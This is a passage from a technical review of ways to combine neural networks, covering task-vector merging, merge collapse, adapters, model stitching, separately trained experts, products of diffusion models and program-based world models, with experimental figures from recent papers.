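Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis, states exactly when the tasks do not interfere. Let *D*<sub>t</sub> be the set of inputs that belong to task *t*, with no input in two sets, and let α<sub>t</sub> be the amount of each task vector that we add. The merged network *f* must satisfy

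$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)&\text{if }x\in D_t\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

When task vectors are added together, each one must leave the model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs unchanged. Favero calls this property weight disentanglement. Consider a model that outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>2</sub> is always zero in the first task and *x*<sub>1</sub> is always zero in the second. Training on the first task changes only *w*<sub>1</sub> and training on the second changes only *w*<sub>2</sub>, so we can add both changes without hurting performance on either task. If *x*<sub>1</sub> were 1 throughout the second task, the first task's change to *w*<sub>1</sub> would shift every output in the second task.

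An earlier explanation of why task arithmetic works was that fine-tuning moves the parameters so little that the output changes almost linearly. Favero tested this on image classifiers by adding the task vectors of eight tasks. The merged networks averaged 71.4% accuracy in a smaller model and 85.1% in a larger one. When Favero replaced the networks with their linear approximations, accuracy fell to 57.1% and 75.2%, so linearity cannot fully explain the results. However, the approximations interfered with one another less, and fine-tuning them directly raised accuracy to 76.5% and 88.5%. Disentanglement appeared only in networks that had been through general training, not in those with random parameters, and it held only for small steps away from the base model.

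The larger model kept 88.8% of its specialists' accuracy after ordinary merging and the smaller one kept 76.5%, an early sign that larger size makes merging easier.

Keeping skills from interfering, as the condition requires, does not combine them. Suppose one specialist learns mathematics in English and another learns Japanese from novels. A mathematics problem in Japanese belongs to neither task, so a merged model that met the condition perfectly would answer it exactly as the base model does.

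### Do larger models merge better?

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. The team trained eight specialists from Google's PaLM-2 language model at each of four sizes (1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters), for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. They then merged two, four, six or eight specialists at a time using four methods, in 384 experiments. They scored each merged model relative to its specialists, where 1 means that it matched their performance on their own tasks.

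Larger models scored higher with few exceptions, and their scores held up better as more specialists were merged. The quality of the base model also mattered a great deal, even between models of the same size. With the plain 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. When the base model had first been trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

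Merges of more than six specialists from the larger instruction-following models beat a single model trained on all eight tasks together when tested on kinds of task that no specialist had learned. The choice of merging method made little difference at 64 billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues suggest that such models have so much spare capacity that the details of the method no longer matter, which is similar to the explanation for wide image classifiers.

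Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula. They built 10,866 merged models from bases of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to nine specialists in fields such as algebra, biology and programming. For a base model with *N* parameters and *k* specialists, the average loss closely followed

$$L(N,k)=L_*+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+\frac{A_0}{N^{\gamma}(k+b)}$$

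where the other symbols are constants fitted to the measurements. The first two terms are a floor that no number of specialists can lower. The last term shrinks as specialists join, because the average of *k* randomly chosen task vectors varies only 1/*k* as much as a single one does, and near the base model this variation adds to the loss in proportion. If *b* is zero, five specialists achieve 90% of the improvement that nine would. The measured figure was a little over 85% with five and reached 90% with six. Measurements with one, two and four specialists were enough to forecast the rest of the curve.

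Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. They report that the loss with nine specialists was 42% lower for a model with 32 billion parameters than for the smallest model. Most of that drop is weak evidence that merging gets easier, because larger models have a lower loss even without merging. The last term of the formula is more relevant, and it was small and stayed roughly flat or fell slightly as models grew. Yadav and colleagues provide better evidence because they score each merged model relative to specialists of the same size.

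The formula lets an engineer use a few measurements to predict the loss from merging huge networks, but only as an average over many possible selections of specialists. Scores on practical tests also levelled off sooner than the loss did. When a merged model fails, an engineer has no messages between specialists to read.

### Merges that collapse

Both of those studies used specialists from controlled training, although Wang and colleagues also tried some public models. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead used published models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, merged selections from twelve public versions of each, and ran the merged models through sixteen standard tests. Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably improved on the base model,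 generally by less than 1%.

Some merges do far worse than that. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) combined two models with 7 billion parameters each, one specialized in mathematics and the other in programming. The two scored 84.4% and 81.8% on a test of school mathematics problems, but the model made by merging them with task arithmetic scored 22.0%. Seven of the 22 merges the researchers examined performed well below the base model.

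They trace the collapse to disagreement between the task vectors. If *K* specialists change the same parameter by τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>K</sub>, with average τ̄, the interference at that parameter is

$$I=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k^2-\bar\tau^{\,2}$$

For changes of +3 and −1, the average is 1, the mean square is 5 and the interference is 4. A warning score based on interference takes a few minutes to compute and requires no test questions. A threshold on the score flagged five of the seven destructive merges with no false alarms. Lee and colleagues then correctly predicted the outcomes of twelve out of fourteen new merges.

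This method assesses a combination of opaque networks before anyone builds it, and it mostly worked. But the score depends on comparing the specialists' parameters with each other, so it describes the set and could not be listed on a data sheet for any one specialist.

One of the new merges averaged a model trained further on Japanese web pages with one trained further on biomedical abstracts. More intensive training improved each model in its own field but pushed the pair over the threshold, and the averaged model's performance collapsed, as predicted. Sculley and colleagues' improvement deadlock, in which better parts make a worse system, can evidently occur inside a single set of parameters.

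Lee and colleagues also devised a repair that averages the task vectors and then keeps only the largest changes. It raised the school mathematics score from 22.0% to 81.4%. But on harder problems, the mathematics specialist scored 53.6% and the repaired merge only 30.2%. The repair prevents severe failure mainly by keeping the model close to its base, and the model loses much of the specialist's skill.

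### Adapters are small, and still hard to combine

If large networks merge badly because so many parameters change, smaller changes might combine better. A LoRA adapter makes such a change by keeping the base model's parameters fixed and adding the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter with eight columns in *B* and eight rows in *A* has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. An adapter therefore has few parameters and a short description, and it usually serves one narrow task.

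Combining separately trained adapters nevertheless remains difficult, according to *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026). One cause is similar to the reordering problem. Only the product *BA* affects the model, and many pairs of tables have the same product. With single numbers, *B* = 2 and *A* = 3 give 6, and so do *B* = 6 and *A* = 1. But if we average the two *B*s and the two *A*s, we get 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 6. The choice of pair makes no difference while an adapter works alone, but it matters when a method tries to connect the tables of different adapters. Adding the products avoids this problem, but the products can still interfere with each other.

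*LoRAtorio* (2025) reports that image quality drops quickly when users load several adapters into one image model. For language models, *Position* (2025) uses theory and artificial reasoning tasks to show that merging adapters, or routing between them, has limits on new tasks that need a combination of skills. The paper urges researchers to pause their efforts to recycle adapters.

Combining adapters gave uneven results in a small experiment in *LatentSkill* (2026). An agent in a simulated household had one adapter for examining objects and another for picking them up. With the first adapter alone, it completed 8 of 13 examination tasks in familiar settings and 13 of 18 in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers added the second adapter directly, it completed 9 and 11. When they instead split the adapters into components and included the shared components only once, it completed 11 and 14.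 With 31 tasks in all, differences of one or two could be chance. The better method still makes sense, because two adapters that contain the same general advice would otherwise apply it twice.

Adapters are about as compact as parts for language models get, but small adapters often fail to keep most of their abilities when merged. This is evidence that compactness is not enough for composition. The large specialists that Yadav and colleagues merged kept most of their abilities.

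### Connecting internal signals

Networks of different shapes have no matching parameters to average, but engineers can still connect them through their internal signals. In stitching, the first layers of one network process the input, a small added layer translates the resulting signals, and the later layers of a second network produce the output. Training usually changes only the translating layer, called the stitch.

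The simplest stitch is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear stitches between smaller and larger language models from the same family, trained on the same data. Even so, the combined model performed worse than the second model. Results also depend on where the models are joined. *KLAS* (2026) joined blocks of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to blocks of one with 3 billion. Joining them where their internal predictions of the next word were most alike produced a smaller model with slightly better answers than choosing the join by counting layers.

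In *BridgeKV* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reads a long text and one with 1 billion parameters writes the answer, which takes less computation than having the large model do both. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and trained stitches convert the large model's store into one that the small model can use. The answers scored 64.38 for overlap with reference answers when the stitches were linear, and 66.99 when a nonlinear correction was added. Adding more linear layers to a purely linear stitch would not help, because a series of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map.

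Engineers use the same approach to let language models work with pictures. They freeze a trained image network and train a connector that turns its signals into the kind of vectors the language model receives for words. They can also freeze the language model and train only the connector, using captioned pictures. If the image network describes each patch of a picture with 1,024 numbers and the language model uses 4,096 per word, a linear connector needs about 4.2 million parameters. That is less than a thousandth of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter language model, so a compact connector can join two large networks.

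Unlike a text interface, a connector fits one particular pair of networks. Replacing the image network would probably make the old connector useless. Connecting ten networks to one another would take 90 one-way connectors. If all ten used a common internal format, they would need only 20, one into the format and one out of it for each network. Ramstead and colleagues hope to achieve this kind of reduction by describing all interactions between objects as forces.

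### Do large networks arrive at a common format?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. If this is right, scaling would make networks easier to connect without anyone planning for it.

The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity between networks. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of the networks' internal signals, and others compare which examples have the most similar signals in each network. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the original trend appeared only in a measure of the second kind, the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours.

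Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity scores even when there is no real agreement. To correct for this, they shuffled the examples so that the two networks' signals no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in how networks arrange the examples as a whole largely disappeared, but agreement about which examples are neighbours remained, including between image and text networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that networks increasingly agree on these neighbours but not on the distances between them.

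Suppose one network places three examples on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each example has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but a linear connector that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must send 3 to 3, far from 100. Shared neighbourhoods may therefore make a connector possible without making it simple, which would fit with linear stitches falling short between language models.

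Overlap between networks' neighbour lists collapses on larger sets of examples, and some researchers have concluded that different networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to the test itself. A network's ten nearest neighbours among a million examples are much closer to one another than its ten nearest among a thousand, so overlap in the larger set requires networks to match on finer distinctions. The paper argues that the rival accounts use stricter or looser criteria of similarity and so need not contradict each other. None of these measures tests whether a connector works. For now, convergence is a reason to expect that connecting large networks will be feasible, but engineers still have to train the connectors.

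### Experts trained apart and combined later

The most ambitious joins plan for composition from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted organisations to contribute to one language model without sharing their data. They relied on both of the things that help elsewhere, a common starting point and trained connections:

1. Everyone receives the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
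2. Each organisation copies the model's feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one word at a time) and trains only the copy, the "expert", on its own data. The original blocks run alongside it, frozen.
3. The organisation also trains a short vector that represents its expert. A router compares these vectors with the signals for each word to decide which experts to use.
4. To assemble the final model, engineers put the experts side by side and stack the vectors into one router.

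Each expert is trained with the frozen public model and without the other experts, so it learns to work with them only indirectly. In an experiment with four data sets, the combined model averaged 46.7 over eight groups of tests. Some extra training of the router on public data raised this to 47.8. The public model scored 36.9, and a model made by averaging all the models' parameters scored 39.6. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

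When the researchers trained the experts without the frozen partner, the combined score dropped from 46.7 to 38.8, and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3. The experts were equally large in both cases, so how they were trained evidently mattered more than their size. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but most other scores barely changed. The full version has 37 billion parameters, so even very large experts can be removable.

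The recipe needed changes for later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that a tool-use expert learned almost nothing if the layers it shared with the public model stayed frozen. It scored 20.3, compared with 46.4 when some of those layers could change. Their method, BAR, therefore lets each expert change shared layers, averages the changed versions when the experts are combined, and then trains a small router.

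BAR scored 49.1 overall with experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. Repeating the later training on all the data at once produced a model that scored 47.8, and repeating an earlier stage as well raised that to 50.5. Averaging whole models that had each gone through that earlier stage produced a model that scored 6.5, compared with 31.3 for the model they all started from. A rival method that trained the experts as fully independent models produced a better mathematics expert, but its combined model scored lower than BAR overall, at 46.7.

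BAR's experts are also largely replaceable. Replacing the programming expert with a newer one raised the combined programming score by 16.5 points and lowered no other score by more than half a point. This is what advocates of interchangeable specialists want, and here each part has billions of parameters.

Testing the experts separately still did not fully show how the combined model would perform. The combined model scored 38.7 on conversation, ten points below the original model, while full retraining lost only about five. Running fewer experts per word to save computing also caused a drop in mathematics that nobody could have predicted from the experts' separate scores. The combined model scored 55.1 with four of its five experts active but 19.5 with three, although the mathematics expert had scored 55.8 when paired with only the original model.

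Morrison and colleagues can replace any expert on its own, but because the experts share a starting point, improving the original model means retraining them all. The packed text in Parnas's first design created the same problem, because every module relied on it and had to change when it did.

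## Combining probability models

Engineers can combine probability models by multiplying the probabilities they assign, without merging their parameters. If one model gives high probability to pictures of dogs and another to oil paintings, the product is high only for pictures that are probable under both, such as oil paintings of dogs. Researchers call this a product of experts. A few lines of algebra give the complete result for some compact models. With deep networks, multiplication defines the combined model, but engineers still have to find outputs that are probable under it.

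### Two Gaussians

Suppose that two models each describe a number *x* with a Gaussian (a bell curve). Both have variance 1, but the first has mean 0 and the second has mean 2. Their product is

$$p_1(x)\,p_2(x)\;\propto\; e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{-(x-2)^2/2}\;=\;e^{-1}\,e^{-(x-1)^2}$$

This is another Gaussian, with mean 1 and variance ½. It is narrower than either original because *x* must be plausible under both. The area under the raw product is about 0.104, so we divide by that number, called the normalising constant *Z*, to make the probabilities add up to 1.

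The general rule is nearly as simple. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses a version in which each model *j* has a mean *m*<sub>j</sub>, a variance σ<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> and a weight *w*<sub>j</sub> that sets its influence:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_j\frac{w_j}{\sigma_j^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_j\frac{w_j\,m_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

A hundred Gaussians combine into one Gaussian that still takes only two numbers to describe, and one can predict its behavior without running or testing anything. Advocates of small models admire this kind of composition in equations.

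The benefit comes from the Gaussian's form as well as its short description. Suppose that each of ten models is a blend of ten Gaussians, which takes about thirty numbers to describe. Multiplying the models together gives a blend of up to ten billion Gaussians. The ten short descriptions still specify this blend, but writing it out term by term is no longer short.

### Why deep models need a search

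No such formula exists for two deep networks. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers between 0 and 255, so there are about 10<sup>29592</sup> possible pictures, and *Z* is a sum over all of them. We can still compare two pictures if both models supply probabilities, because *Z* cancels when we divide one picture's product by the other's. A program can therefore determine which of two pictures is more probable under the combined model, but this comparison does not give it a way to find probable pictures.

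The simplest search draws samples from one model and keeps those that satisfy the other. If the second model imposes ten independent requirements and one sample in ten meets each, the search needs ten billion samples on average to find one that meets them all.

Language models produce text one word at a time. *Compositional Generative Modeling* (Du and Kaelbling, 2024) explains why multiplying two models' probabilities for each next word does not give the product of their probabilities for whole texts. Suppose two models write two-word phrases, and each starts with "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time. After "hot", one always writes "soup" and the other always writes "tea". After "cold", both write "water". The only phrase possible under both models is "cold water", but multiplying word by word chooses "hot" half the time, and then no second word is possible. To choose the first word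 correctly, a program has to consider every way the phrase could continue. Both models are tiny tables, so their size cannot be the cause of the difficulty.

Cleverer searches don't always help. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that some products are practically impossible to sample if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes. A one-way function *f* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A model of pairs (*s*, *f*(*s*)), in which *s* is random, is easy to sample because a program can pick *s* and compute *f*(*s*). Suppose this model is multiplied by a second one that favours pairs whose second half is close to a given value. A sample from the product would reveal an *s* that produces that value, which would reverse *f*. The full proof encodes *f*(*s*) so that a neural network of moderate size can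 represent the first model accurately.

The function *f* can be a short program, like the hash functions engineers use every day, and the second model is even simpler. So two compact models can have a product that nobody can sample. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes another hardness result, by Bruna and Han, in which the first model is just a row of fair coin flips. Mathematicians constructed these worst cases to be hard, and everyday pictures may be much easier. But the worst cases rule out any general guarantee that the product of two compact models is easy to sample.

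### Adding the directions of two diffusion models

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to remove it. In effect, at each noise level the network learns the score, which is the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy picture more probable. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows these directions as the noise level falls.

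Scores look ideal for multiplication. Mathematically, the score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, and the unknown constant disappears because its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla\log\frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{Z}=\nabla\log p_1(x)+\nabla\log p_2(x)$$

Running both networks and adding their directions gives the correct direction for clean pictures but not, in general, for noisy ones. The sampler needs the score of the product after noise has blurred it, whereas the sum is the score of the product of two models that were blurred separately.

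If we add noise of variance *s* to each of the two Gaussians, their variances become 1 + *s*, and the product of the noisy versions has variance (1 + *s*)/2. If we multiply first and then add the noise, the variance is ½ + *s*. The two variances are equal when *s* is zero, but when *s* is 9 they are 5 and 9.5. The summed directions therefore pull samples too strongly towards the mean. A standard sampler that starts with a lot of noise and removes it in many small random steps will produce samples with variance ⅓ instead of ½. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) warns of a similar error when people average the scores of several models.

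Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, blamed the sampler for such failures, not the models. The summed score is exactly right for a different series of distributions, the products of the separately blurred models, and that series also ends at the correct product. Their remedy is to pause at each noise level and repeat the following step several times:

$$x\leftarrow x+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\big(\nabla\log p_1(x)+\nabla\log p_2(x)\big)+\eta\,\varepsilon$$

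Here η is a small step size and ε is fresh random noise. With enough small steps, the samples converge to the product distribution for that noise level, and the sampler can move to the next level. For the two Gaussians, the variance of the samples converges to (1 + *s*)/2, which reaches the correct ½ when the noise is gone.

The researchers also trained networks that supply both a direction and a probability, up to a constant factor. The sampler can then compare each proposed step with the current position and reject some of the steps that lower the probability, which corrects the error due to finite step sizes.

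One test used a network trained on pictures of simple shapes, which takes the position of one shape as its input. The team combined the network with itself, using a different position each time, and counted the pictures with every cube in the right place:

| Network and sampler | One cube | Three cubes | Five cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only, ordinary sampler | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Directions only, best corrected sampler | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
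| Probabilities as well, best corrected sampler | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

The improvement was larger when the team multiplied a general image model by a classifier, a network that recognises what a picture shows. According to a classifier, 18.6% of the pictures showed the requested kind of object with the ordinary sampler, compared with 89.9% with a corrected sampler. The corrected samplers can take five times as long, and networks that supply probabilities double the memory and computing needed. The method also fails when the two models have no outputs in common, because their product is then zero everywhere.

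Another kind of correction runs many samples at once, gives each a weight that records how far it has strayed from the intended product, and periodically copies the samples with large weights and drops those with small ones. The weights can in principle correct almost any way of moving the samples, but a poor choice leaves nearly all the weight on a few samples, and finding the ideal choice is generally intractable. *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (Kim, Ahn and Chertkov, 2026) derives a rule for making this choice without trial and error. The sampler follows the summed direction at a strength of 1/*B*, where *B* is the sum of the models' weights in the product. For the two Gaussians, the strength is one half and every sample keeps the same weight, so no correction is needed. For other models, the rule limits how fast the sample weights can grow at each moment,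 but it doesn't guarantee the best samples, and other strengths sometimes worked better in the paper's experiments.

### Deciding what the combination should look like

Even a perfect sampler of the product may not produce the intended picture. Suppose one model has learned pictures with a single object in the lower left corner and another has learned pictures with a single object in the upper right. A picture with both objects has zero probability under each model, so it also has zero probability under the product.

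Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, therefore define success differently. Someone first chooses which aspect of each model to keep, such as the lower left corner or the style of painting. A combination is correct if each chosen aspect has the same distribution as in the model it came from. To achieve this, they multiply the models but divide by a background model *p*<sub>b</sub>:

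$$\hat p(x)\;\propto\; p_b(x)\prod_i\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

A two-pixel example shows the effect of dividing by the background model, in which each pixel is lit 1% of the time. Model 1 lights the first pixel 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and model 2 does the reverse. In the plain product of the two models, each pixel is equally likely to be lit or unlit, because 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, so both are lit in only a quarter of pictures. Dividing by the background cancels model 2's factor for the first pixel and model 1's factor for the second. Each pixel is then lit 99% of the time, and both are lit in 98% of pictures.

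Bradley and colleagues prove that this works when each model controls a separate set of pixels, independently of the rest, and matches the background everywhere else. The sets must also be independent of one another in the background. Because the noise affects each pixel separately and never mixes the sets, adding the directions is right at every noise level, and the ordinary sampler works without correction.

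They tested the theory on pictures of up to nine objects, using networks with 124 million parameters. In one setting, each object model was trained on a single object in a fixed place, and the background model on an empty scene. The combination worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, probably because objects cast shadows and overlap. When the background model was instead trained on pictures with one object in a random place, the combination failed completely and often produced no objects. When the training pictures contained up to five objects each, a background model of similarly cluttered scenes worked well, even for somewhat more than five objects. The networks were the same size in every case, so the choice of background explains the different results.

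The theory extends to abstract properties such as style, provided that each model controls its own part of some set of features. The formula defines a correct combination even if nobody knows what those features are. But sampling from that combination can be hard. In an experiment with coloured objects, yellow combined well with blue, cyan and magenta but not with red, green, brown or grey, although the formula defines a correct combination for every pair. More sophisticated samplers also failed on the difficult colours. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the combined distribution may change abruptly as the noise level falls, even when each model changes smoothly.

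They also tried SDXL, a widely used image generator. Combining a version fine-tuned on thirty photographs of one researcher's dog with a prompt for an oil painting produced oil paintings of the dog. "Photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but badly with "photo of a horse", because dog and horse both specify the picture's subject. As with Favero's condition for adding task vectors, success depends on whether the parts interfere with each other.

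### The case for smaller generative models

Byrnes doubted in 2020 that anyone could easily combine deep generative models. Du and Kaelbling are more optimistic and argue that researchers should build large generative systems from smaller models instead of training ever larger single ones.

Their main argument is that combining smaller models can require less data. Suppose that four variables, A, B, C and D, can each take *K* values. Learning an arbitrary joint distribution takes a number of examples proportional to *K*<sup>4</sup>. If A and B are each independent of the other variables, three smaller models can learn A, B and the pair (C, D) separately, using numbers of examples proportional to *K*, *K* and *K*<sup>2</sup>. When *K* is 10, that is roughly 120 units of data instead of 10,000. The combined model can also handle combinations of A and B values that never occurred in training.

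The saving depends on A and B being independent. If they affect each other, the smaller models will miss that dependence however much data they have. A single large network also doesn't have to learn an arbitrary table, and may need far fewer than *K*<sup>4</sup> examples if training leads it to treat A and B separately. Du and Kaelbling's calculation shows the value of knowing the structure in advance, which is greatest when data is scarce.

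Their examples fit this reading. With only a few recorded runs through a maze to learn from, a model that joined short pieces of path simulated movement more accurately than a model of whole paths. A program can plan a route by multiplying a model of possible paths by one that favours the right start and finish, without retraining either. A robot can arrange objects by combining one model per constraint, such as "these two must not collide". Other examples use large models. One system plans tasks by multiplying a language model, a video model and a model of actions, and another changes the style of a large video model's output by multiplying the model by a small one.

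The paper's most striking result is weaker evidence. Five copies of GPT-3.5 scored 58.0% on a set of mathematics problems, while the more expensive GPT-4 scored 55.0%, but each figure has a margin of nearly three points. The copies also worked together by reading one another's answers, not by multiplying their probabilities. Du and Kaelbling say that smaller models would be easier to understand and monitor, but do not test this.

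They acknowledge that people currently have to specify in advance how the models fit together, and that a flexible system would need to discover the structure and the weight of each model. Existing methods for discovering parts assume that the data divides into independent factors, but real data often contains accidental correlations, which can cause these methods to find the wrong parts.

### Short programs written by a large network

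*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the difficulty of multiplying deep networks by multiplying short programs instead. Its system learns to predict two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, so that an agent can plan. A typical program might encode the rule that a player who presses "left" on a platform moves left at a certain speed. Another might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies.

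Each program gives a probability distribution for the next moment of the game, peaked at the value it predicts. For everything else, the program assigns equal probability to every value, which has no effect when multiplied. A program about skulls can therefore join the collection without disturbing a program about platforms. The combined prediction for the next state *o* is

$$p(o)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

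where the weight θ<sub>i</sub> reflects how well program *i* fits what happened in the game.

The researchers made *Z* easy to compute by assuming that, given the history of the game, each feature of each object is independent of the others. With twenty features of fifty possible values each, a joint calculation would cover about 10<sup>34</sup> combinations, while separate calculations would cover only 1,000 values in total.

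GPT-4o, a large language model, writes the programs. It receives a few moments from a recording of less than a minute, suggests causes for what changed, and writes each one as a short Python program. An ordinary optimisation method then fits the programs' weights, and the system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. The process repeats with new data as the agent plays.

| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
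|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained by trial and error, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best among the methods with little data, and it was the only one to score in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must reach a key without touching a skull. The agent reached the key in five of nine attempts, three with each set of programs. PoE-World also handled the rearranged games without a new recording. But it lost at Pong by about 21 points to 9, while a network with enough practice won easily. On frames from random play, PoE-World predicted every moving object correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

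The system also depends on a conventional program that turns the screen into a list of objects. The researchers had to repair that program by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

The whole collection is not compact. It has more than 4,000 lines for Montezuma's Revenge, while WorldCoder's single program has fewer than 100 but wrongly lets the player fly. The advantage came from dividing the model into parts that people or programs can check, weight and delete one at a time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that this division is separate from the choice between code and networks, since a network can also have separate factors and a program can be a single block.

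PoE-World suggests a division of labour that the argument about large networks tends to leave out. GPT-4o proposes parts, and the recorded game determines which ones are kept. GPT-4o is far too large for anyone to reason about, but nobody needs to, because it takes no part in the predictions. A run costs about $20 in language model fees. Beck's proposed library of object models would need thousands of entries, and a large network could plausibly write many of them.

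### Finding the right combination

A library of models is useful only if a system can find the right ones. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five models from a hundred, even before anyone sets their weights. PoE-World avoids this search by including every program and removing the bad ones during fitting. Because the programs are fixed and *Z* is computable, the fit has no false peaks where an optimiser could get stuck. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep models whose *Z* is unknown.

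Choosing weights is hard. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that models are rarely equally reliable, and that common methods give each model one weight for all situations. A model that draws faces well and hands badly would need a different weight for each. *CMAD* (2026) learns to steer several diffusion models towards a specified goal for their combined output, rather than fixing a product of the models in advance.

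Learning the parts and their division of work at the same time can fail in a more basic way. In *Composition and Decomposition of GANs*, Harn, Chen and Jojic (2019) trained GANs, an older kind of image generator, on pictures of digits against plain backgrounds. The system learned the backgrounds correctly when they supplied a finished digit generator and the rule for pasting a digit onto a background. When they supplied only the rule, one generator could learn to produce the whole picture, leaving the other unused, because the pictures alone did not determine where one part should end and the other begin.

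*Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition* (Huang, Lin and Du, 2026) uses composition to improve Qwen-Image, a large modern image generator. Such generators learn mostly from short captions and leave out many details when a description is several paragraphs long. The paper's method, PRISM, turns a long description into a few internal components, runs the image model once for each and adds the resulting directions. On a test with descriptions averaging about 285 tokens, PRISM raised the share of described people, animals and objects that appeared in the picture from 40.5% to 46.8%.

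Splitting the description into sentences did not work, because a sentence such as "Its roof is red" means little without the house. In a comparison using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller generator, sentence splitting produced 14.0% of the described things, and learned components produced 29.5%. But a version with a single learned component, and therefore no composition, produced 29.0%. Composition helped mainly with background, lighting and style, where accuracy rose from 78.9% to 85.3%. It also helped more as descriptions grew longer than those in training.

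PRISM deals with noisy directions during training instead of during sampling. Huang and colleagues keep the image model fixed and adjust the components until the sum of the directions removes the noise correctly at every level. This is good evidence that a large network can take part in such a composition, but the parts are several runs of one network, not models that different teams built. The components also suit only the network that guided their training, so the researchers had to train PRISM separately for each image generator.

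## Training a system made of several parts

PRISM's developers trained new components around a fixed image generator. Engineers often want to train all the parts of a system together, so that each part adapts to the others. Advocates of modular AI say that such training requires compact or cleanly separated parts. The best support for this view is mathematical and concerns parts with few inputs, regardless of how many parameters they have.

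### Functions built from parts with few inputs

Suppose a network has to approximate an unknown function to within 0.1, and all we know is that the output never changes faster than the inputs. For a function of one input between 0 and 1, knowing the value at about ten points is enough. Two inputs need a grid of about 100 points, and eight inputs need about 100 million. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

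Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compared shallow networks, which have one layer of units between input and output, with deep networks, whose structure can match that of the function being approximated. One of their examples is a function of eight inputs made of seven two-input parts arranged in a tree. Four parts take the eight inputs in pairs, two parts combine those four results in pairs, and the last part turns the resulting two values into the output.

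For *n* inputs, an error of at most ε and smoothness *m* (how many times one can differentiate the function and still get well-behaved results), the numbers of units grow as

$$N_{\text{shallow}}\sim\varepsilon^{-n/m},\qquad N_{\text{deep}}\sim(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

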